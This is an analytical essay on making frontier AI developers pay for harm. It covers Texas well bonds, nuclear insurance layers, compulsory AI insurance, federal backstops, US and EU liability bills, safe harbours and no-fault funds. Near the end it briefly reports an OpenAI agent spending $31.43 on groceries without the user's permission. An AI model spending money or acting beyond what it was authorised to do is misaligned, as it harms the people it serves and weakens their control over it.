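A producer with up to ten wells could satisfy the rule with a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needed a $250,000 bond. Although these bonds were small, many small producers left the industry. The figures below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, where each year starts in March.

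| Producers by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Most of their production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Output among the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Some of the lost production may have done more harm than good.

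Pollution fell too. Departing producers abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Relative to the number of sites they had operated, the fall was 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, and by 51% when compared with Louisiana, which didn't change its rules at the time.

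The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower had only statewide blowout figures, so he couldn't tell whether small producers accounted for the drop in blowouts. He also measured the drop from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, although the rule took effect nine months later. Producers may have prepared early, but something else may have contributed.

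According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), private sureties and insurers based their prices on each producer's finances and safety record, which helped drive out the small producers with the worst records. Violations by large producers hardly changed.

The Texas evidence is more encouraging about poorly funded AI start-ups than about frontier AI. Four-fifths of the Texas producers had revenue below about $1 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the large producers, which already had enough to lose.

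The bonds solved only part of the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in Texas have no owner because the company that owned them is bankrupt or no longer exists. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells tend to pass to low-value companies, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing model to a company with few assets, unless the buyer had to post a bond of the same size.

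### How the nuclear scheme pays for an accident

An oil well can do only limited damage. Congress created a much larger scheme for nuclear accidents with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the scheme's layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
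|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | All operators, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge, if that isn't enough | All operators, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

Nuclear operators pay for their own insurance every year, at an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay nothing into the second layer until an accident causes more than $500 million of damage. Operators would then contribute for all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $24.7 million a year per reactor. At that rate, collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

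After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it much easier for victims to win. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at the total of these layers, about $16.3 billion.

No American nuclear accident has led to claims beyond the first layer of coverage. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They were already paying living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave.

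### Mutual monitoring or subsidy?

Supporters can point out that an operator with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, which gives it a good reason to care how other operators run theirs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent that AI policy can learn from.

Nuclear operators do monitor each other. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. But Congress had created the shared layer of insurance four years earlier, when it could cost an operator only $5 million per reactor. The operators probably acted because they feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them.

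The shared layer also does little to punish the operator that caused the accident, because every operator owes the same amount per reactor. If a company with one reactor caused $16 billion of damage, it would contribute about $166 million, or 1%. It would lose more from the damage to its own plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public. But an AI developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid might lose no property of its own.

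Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because operators never pay for harm above it. A $100 billion accident would leave about $84 billion for victims or taxpayers to bear. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody can measure well. At 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor, the uncovered harm would average $840,000 per reactor a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would average $8.4 million, several times the $1.1 million that a single-reactor site pays for its first $500 million of cover.

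The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar release from three reactors at an American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, because the limit would apply to each reactor separately.

The government also used to charge operators for promising to cover some of their liability. Trout explains that the fee was a fixed amount multiplied by the plant's maximum power output. This gave companies a reason to build smaller plants but not to run them more carefully, and a flat fee on a bond has the same weakness.

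### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

Weil's proposal for compulsory AI insurance would tie the amount of cover to what a model can do. Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of cover for an ordinary frontier model, and $20 billion for one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the annual premium is 5% of the cover, the developer saves $950 million a year by removing that ability before deployment.

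This charge varies only with the part of the risk that the tests measure. Two developers with equally capable models would need the same amount of cover even if one protected its model far better against theft, although the insurer might charge that developer less. Developers would also have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities, so someone else would have to run the tests.

### Government as insurer of last resort

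Trout would make the government the insurer for harm that private companies can't cover. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. The fee would reflect the risk of disaster, as estimated in his surveys of experts. Because developers would pay at training, the fee would apply even to models that they use only internally or that someone steals before release.

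Unlike damages, the fee could reflect even the risk of human extinction, because the government would collect it before any harm occurred. If the harm is valued at $40 quadrillion, as earlier, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $40 billion. If three more months of safety work halved that chance, the developer would save $20 billion in fees, more than the $9 billion cost of the delay.

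This result depends entirely on the estimate. At one in 100 million, the fee would be $400 million and delay would save only half of that, so the developer would go ahead. At one in a thousand, the fee would be $40 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

Trout would pay survey respondents more when an answer turned out to be more common than people had predicted. Under certain assumptions, each respondent then does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees, which is one reason Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

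Trout's sample question is how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended only on the answer, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount of computing power. Trout would need to ask about each developer separately to avoid repeating the mistake he found in the nuclear fees.

He would spend some of the money on safety research that every developer can use. The government would add to developers' contributions, giving the most to projects that many of them support. To set a project's total funding, it would take the square root of each developer's contribution, add the roots and square the sum. If five developers each gave $20 million, the project would receive $500 million, of which the government would pay $400 million. That would pay for the alignment method in the earlier example, which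 no developer would fund alone.

### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes a federal backstop that would cover losses above what companies and insurers can pay. It prefers the nuclear model to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. It cites evidence that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and has led to moral hazard.

CSIS takes rough figures for the layers below the backstop from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions. Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers.

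A pool of this size would give rivals only a modest reason to watch each other. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, a disaster at one would cost each of the others $4 billion. An inspection that cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save each of them an expected $4 million, compared with $400 million in the earlier example, where rivals shared much larger damages. A $10 million inspection would be worth buying only if several of them shared the cost.

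CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before putting it into effect. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

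According to CSIS, the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be enough. The government would make no payments in that case, but its promise to cover larger losses would still have value. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a $200 billion loss, the government's expected cost for the part above the other layers would be about $180 million a year. Developers would get this protection free unless the government charged them for it.

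Refusing to promise a backstop might not remove the subsidy, however. Trout argues that a government can't credibly say it will abandon disaster victims or a vital industry, so taxpayers already bear some of the risk. Trout and colleagues also fear that insurers would suddenly withdraw cover after an AI disaster, as they did for terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks. They estimate that $100 billion of direct damage could then cost the economy several trillion dollars. A backstop could prevent much of that secondary loss even if it didn't make developers more careful.

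### Who would set the amount?

Officials can set a bond far too low even when they know what it has to pay for. In 1951 the federal government set the minimum bond for all of a company's oil and gas leases in one state at $25,000, and in 1960 it set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000. By 2019 bonds averaged $2,122 per well, about 3% of the $71,000 it cost to clean one up. The government has since raised the minimums, but Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), which campaigns for higher bonds, reports that a proposed rule would restore the old amounts.

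Producers have argued that bonds can also be too high. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) quotes an owner who would need a $150,000 bond for a well that would cost about $25,000 to plug. In Texas, some legislators tried to repeal parts of the 2001 law two years later, and supporters argued that this would protect small oil businesses (House Research Organization, 2003).

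AI developers could lobby harder than small oil producers, and nobody has an AI equivalent of the $71,000 clean-up bill to check their figures against. Automatic increases would at least stop inflation from reducing the bond's real value. The nuclear scheme, for example, adjusts what operators owe every five years.

A large bond would also protect the biggest developers from competition. Paying $1 billion a year would take about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $200 million of revenue couldn't pay that, and a surety would probably want most of the $20 billion from it as collateral. In Texas, the environment benefited when small producers left, because the worst of them had poor safety records, but nobody has shown that small AI developers are less careful than large ones.

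Requiring the bond only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most start-ups. Small companies could also share the burden through a bonding pool like the one Wyoming has created, which is funded by industry fees and taxes. But a producer that relies on the pool no longer has to convince a surety that it is safe, and screening by sureties seems to have removed some of the worst producers in Texas.

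### When the harm is larger than the bond

A $20 billion bond would cover 0.4% of the damage from a $5 trillion cyberattack. It could still deter a developer if breaking a safety rule could forfeit the bond before anyone was hurt. Texas bonds already work this way to some extent, since the state can claim the money when a producer breaks the rules. Under Tan's similar proposal for AI, a developer would forfeit its money for deploying without a safety certificate.

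Suppose a developer can gain $9 billion by skipping a required test and releasing its model three months early. If it loses the $20 billion bond only after a disaster, and the early release raises the chance of one by 2 percentage points, its expected loss is $400 million. If it loses the bond whenever the regulator catches it skipping the test, and the chance of that is 50%, its expected loss is $10 billion. That is more than it would gain, so it would run the test regardless of how large the possible disaster is.

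This makes the bond a way to enforce regulation, so someone still has to decide which tests are worth requiring. The government could also fine a rich developer $20 billion without requiring a bond. It already does something like this with the contractors who run its nuclear facilities. It covers their liability to the public, up to $16.6 billion for an accident, but can penalise them for breaking safety rules.

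A bond has an advantage over a fine when the developer might be bankrupt or out of reach by the time the fine is due. A foreign company with few American assets would have to deposit $20 billion in the United States before it could sell access to its model there. But it could publish the model's parameters from abroad without posting a bond.

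## Are lawmakers making AI developers more liable or less?

Legislators can change how much a developer expects to pay for harm, and developers can lobby them about it. Most proposals change q, the chance that the developer has to pay, by making cases easier or harder to win. A few change how much of the harm, H, a court can make the developer pay for.

| Law or proposal | Effect on expected liability | Status in December 2026 |
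|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Raises q by treating AI as a product | Not passed |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Raises q by removing the need to prove carelessness | Stalled in committee in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Raises q by removing a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Raises q by easing proof, and H by ending caps | Applies from December 9, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Cuts q almost to zero for the largest disasters | State passed a different AI bill |
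| RISE Act (US) | Lowers q when professionals use the model | Not passed |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Lowers q if it reaches liability rules | Defeated in the Senate in 2025; not passed since |

In the earlier example, the $900 billion company had a 50% chance of having to pay. If a law made payment certain, the harm needed to justify the $50 million safeguard would halve, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. The harm needed to justify the $9 billion delay would also halve, but it would still be $450 billion. If a law instead cut the chance to 5%, the safeguard would be worth buying only for a harm above $50 billion. These bills therefore matter much more for safeguards than for release dates.

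### Bills that would make developers pay more often

Law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI developers on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A legislature would have to impose it.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, about two weeks after Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing about their sons' deaths. The bill would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could adopt stronger rules.

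In the earlier example of a plaintiff who had to win on four points, a statute that settled the developer's duty in her favour would raise her chance of winning from 24% to 34%. She would still have to prove a defect, show that it caused the injury, and overcome a free-speech defence that Congress can't remove because it rests on the Constitution.

Rhode Island's bill goes further and closely follows Weil's case for strict liability. It covers people harmed by a model they were not using. The developer would have to pay if the model did something that would be negligent or criminal if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The victim would not have to show that the developer had trained or tested the model carelessly.

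California's AB 316 is more modest. It stops a company that built, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

Congress is also divided over what platforms owe children. Axios reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care when they design features that keep minors engaged, while the KIDS Act, which the House passed, does not include this requirement.

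Dean Ball thinks new liability laws are unnecessary for now. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, already applies to AI. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, similarly told Axios that existing law can cover much of what is needed. But the two want different things from existing law, and Ball warned in Hyperdimensional that tort suits could bring the software industry's growth to a dramatic halt.

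### Bills that would protect developers

Illinois SB 3444 would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions but was negligent would therefore be liable for $900 million of property damage but not for $1.1 billion.

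Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models to serve clients. The developer would have to publish how the model performs and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The professional would remain responsible for bad advice. That makes sense if she can spot the model's mistakes, but she is less likely to notice a rare fault that the developer could have found in testing.

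The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act will expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled. Both Durbin and Lummis are also leaving the Senate.

Federal law can also override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. According to R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the ban covered laws that impose civil liability specifically on AI systems, but it was unclear how far it applied to general laws. Courts might have read it narrowly, so that it blocked a law like Rhode Island's but still allowed ordinary negligence suits.

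The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the idea to return in another form, and it did in 2026, when the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in ArcaMax). The White House also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. If those penalties included damages, the change could end suits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

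The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *preemption explained* that conflicting state rules hurt start-ups, which can't afford large legal teams. The firm would still let states police harmful conduct within their borders, which tort law arguably does.

Federal preemption of state law has become harder to pass. Before the midterm elections, LawAI calculated that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators' votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they may not get their own bills past President Trump. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. If Congress passes nothing, state tort law will continue to apply.

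### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI has asked for relief from liability. In March 2025, it told the White House that companies working voluntarily with the government should get such relief, including having federal law override state rules on frontier model security. In April 2026, it supported SB 3444, saying the bill focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

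On November 30, the same day Amodei published his essay on pacing AI, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Amodei writes in his November essay that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage and agrees with it. Both also think liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

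Amodei was defending negligence law, not offering to accept strict liability. He wants developers to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and in proportion to their fault. Suppose a hacker uses a model to do $100 million of damage, and a jury finds the hacker 80% to blame and the developer 20%. The developer would pay $20 million, and the victim would have to find the hacker to collect the rest. Some states would let the victim collect the whole $100 million from the developer.

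Anthropic has changed its view of how much liability can achieve. In 2024 it asked California to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor later vetoed, so that it focused on holding companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

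That October, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft bill. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the bill's main power, which would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

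Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft would not exempt models below this threshold from liability and would preserve state common law on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement but objects that the draft would override state safety laws without replacing them with a strong enough federal standard.

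Cimino defended preemption by pointing to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but the Supreme Court has treated victims' lawsuits very differently in those two fields. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state jury from awarding punitive damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's suit over the design, because the word "requirements" in the statute included duties under state tort law. A preemption bill that doesn't explicitly preserve lawsuits could therefore end some of them by accident.

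### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who sued over a company's carelessness by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of a duty of care caused what the AI did. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of leaving companies with too much power over victims.

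A new Product Liability Directive survived, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove that the company was careless, but they still have to prove a defect and causation. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is so technically complex that the victim can't fully prove the defect or causation, a judge can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely.

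The old directive let countries cap what a producer owed for deaths and injuries from a single defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new one ends these caps. It applies only to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, but developers replace their main models so often that it should soon cover most of the models Europeans use.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy, though people can sometimes sue over these under other laws. A job applicant rejected after screening by a biased model would have no claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, so a port forced to close by a cyberattack could not. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

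For frontier AI, the most important gap may be the development-risk defence, which lets a company escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed the defence. In most of Europe, the new strict liability rules may therefore miss the unpredictable failures that Weil wants strict liability to cover.

### What does immunity buy?

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity from liability as a reward for developers that accept outside audits and disclose more. Hyperdimensional suggests two versions of this immunity, known as safe harbours. One would protect developers that submit to a regulator, and the other would protect those that follow the industry's best practices.

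Suppose a developer has a 3% chance of causing $20 billion of harm and, if it does, a 50% chance of having to pay for it. A $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of harm to 1%.

| Rule | Developer's cheapest choice | Total expected cost to it | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Buy the safeguard | $150 million | Yes |
| Immunity for publishing a $1 million safety plan | Publish the plan | $1 million | No |
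| Immunity for passing a $5 million audit that requires the safeguard | Pass the audit | $55 million | Yes |

The audit preserves the safeguard, but the developer has no financial reason to take any precaution the auditor hasn't thought of. If a further $20 million precaution would halve the remaining risk, taking it would save the developer $50 million under liability but nothing under immunity.

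Immunity could ease Ramakrishnan's worry that developers avoid tests whose results could help plaintiffs. But an immune developer that found a flaw would have no financial reason to accept a $1 billion delay to fix it. Disclosing the flaw would reduce the danger only if someone else could stop the release.

A regulator with that power might attract few volunteers. In the earlier testing example, testing and then delaying to fix any flaw cost the developer $40 million more on average than not testing. The developer would join the scheme only if immunity saved it at least that much on other claims. The scheme would therefore appeal most to developers that fear many lawsuits.

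Lawmakers can encourage disclosure while still letting victims sue for damages. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but injured passengers can still sue the airline.

### When a safe harbour rewards paperwork

How well a safe harbour works depends on the inspection behind it. American medical device makers can put a product on the market after a full safety review or, more easily, by showing that it resembles a device already on sale. According to the Supreme Court in *Riegel*, officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on the full review and 20 hours on the easier route. The full review can block lawsuits over a device's design, but the easier route generally does not. SB 3444 would grant protection without any review.

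In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Even so, Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document their safety work thoroughly, because good records help a careful company defend itself. They suggest that a cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear operators, could persuade developers to accept strict standards.

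Even a serious inspector can approve an unsafe product. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, approved Boeing's 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. That approval did not protect Boeing from lawsuits by the victims' families, and the company paid large settlements. Under a safe harbour, the families would have had to bear the loss caused by the regulator's mistake.

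### Paying victims without proving fault

Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Congress created such a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. Certain injuries are presumed to be caused by the vaccine if they appear within a set time. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

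A no-fault fund can also leave victims worse off. Congress protected the makers of COVID-19 vaccines from most lawsuits and sent injured people to a separate government scheme. By 2025 that scheme had received about 14,000 COVID-19 claims and paid only a few dozen.

Most AI injuries would be harder to list than vaccine reactions. A fund could quickly pay for small, obvious losses, such as the $31.43 that an OpenAI agent spent on groceries for a journalist without his permission. But in a suicide case, it would have to decide, as a court would, whether the person would have died without the chatbot.

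A fund could work better for harm that nobody can trace. In the earlier example, where a model was responsible for 23% of frauds but no victim could win in court, a fund could pay each victim 23% of her loss and collect the money from developers. If the fund charged developers according to their sales, one that made its model useless to fraudsters would pay as much as one with equal sales that did nothing. To reward the careful developer, the fund would have to test how readily each model helps with fraud.
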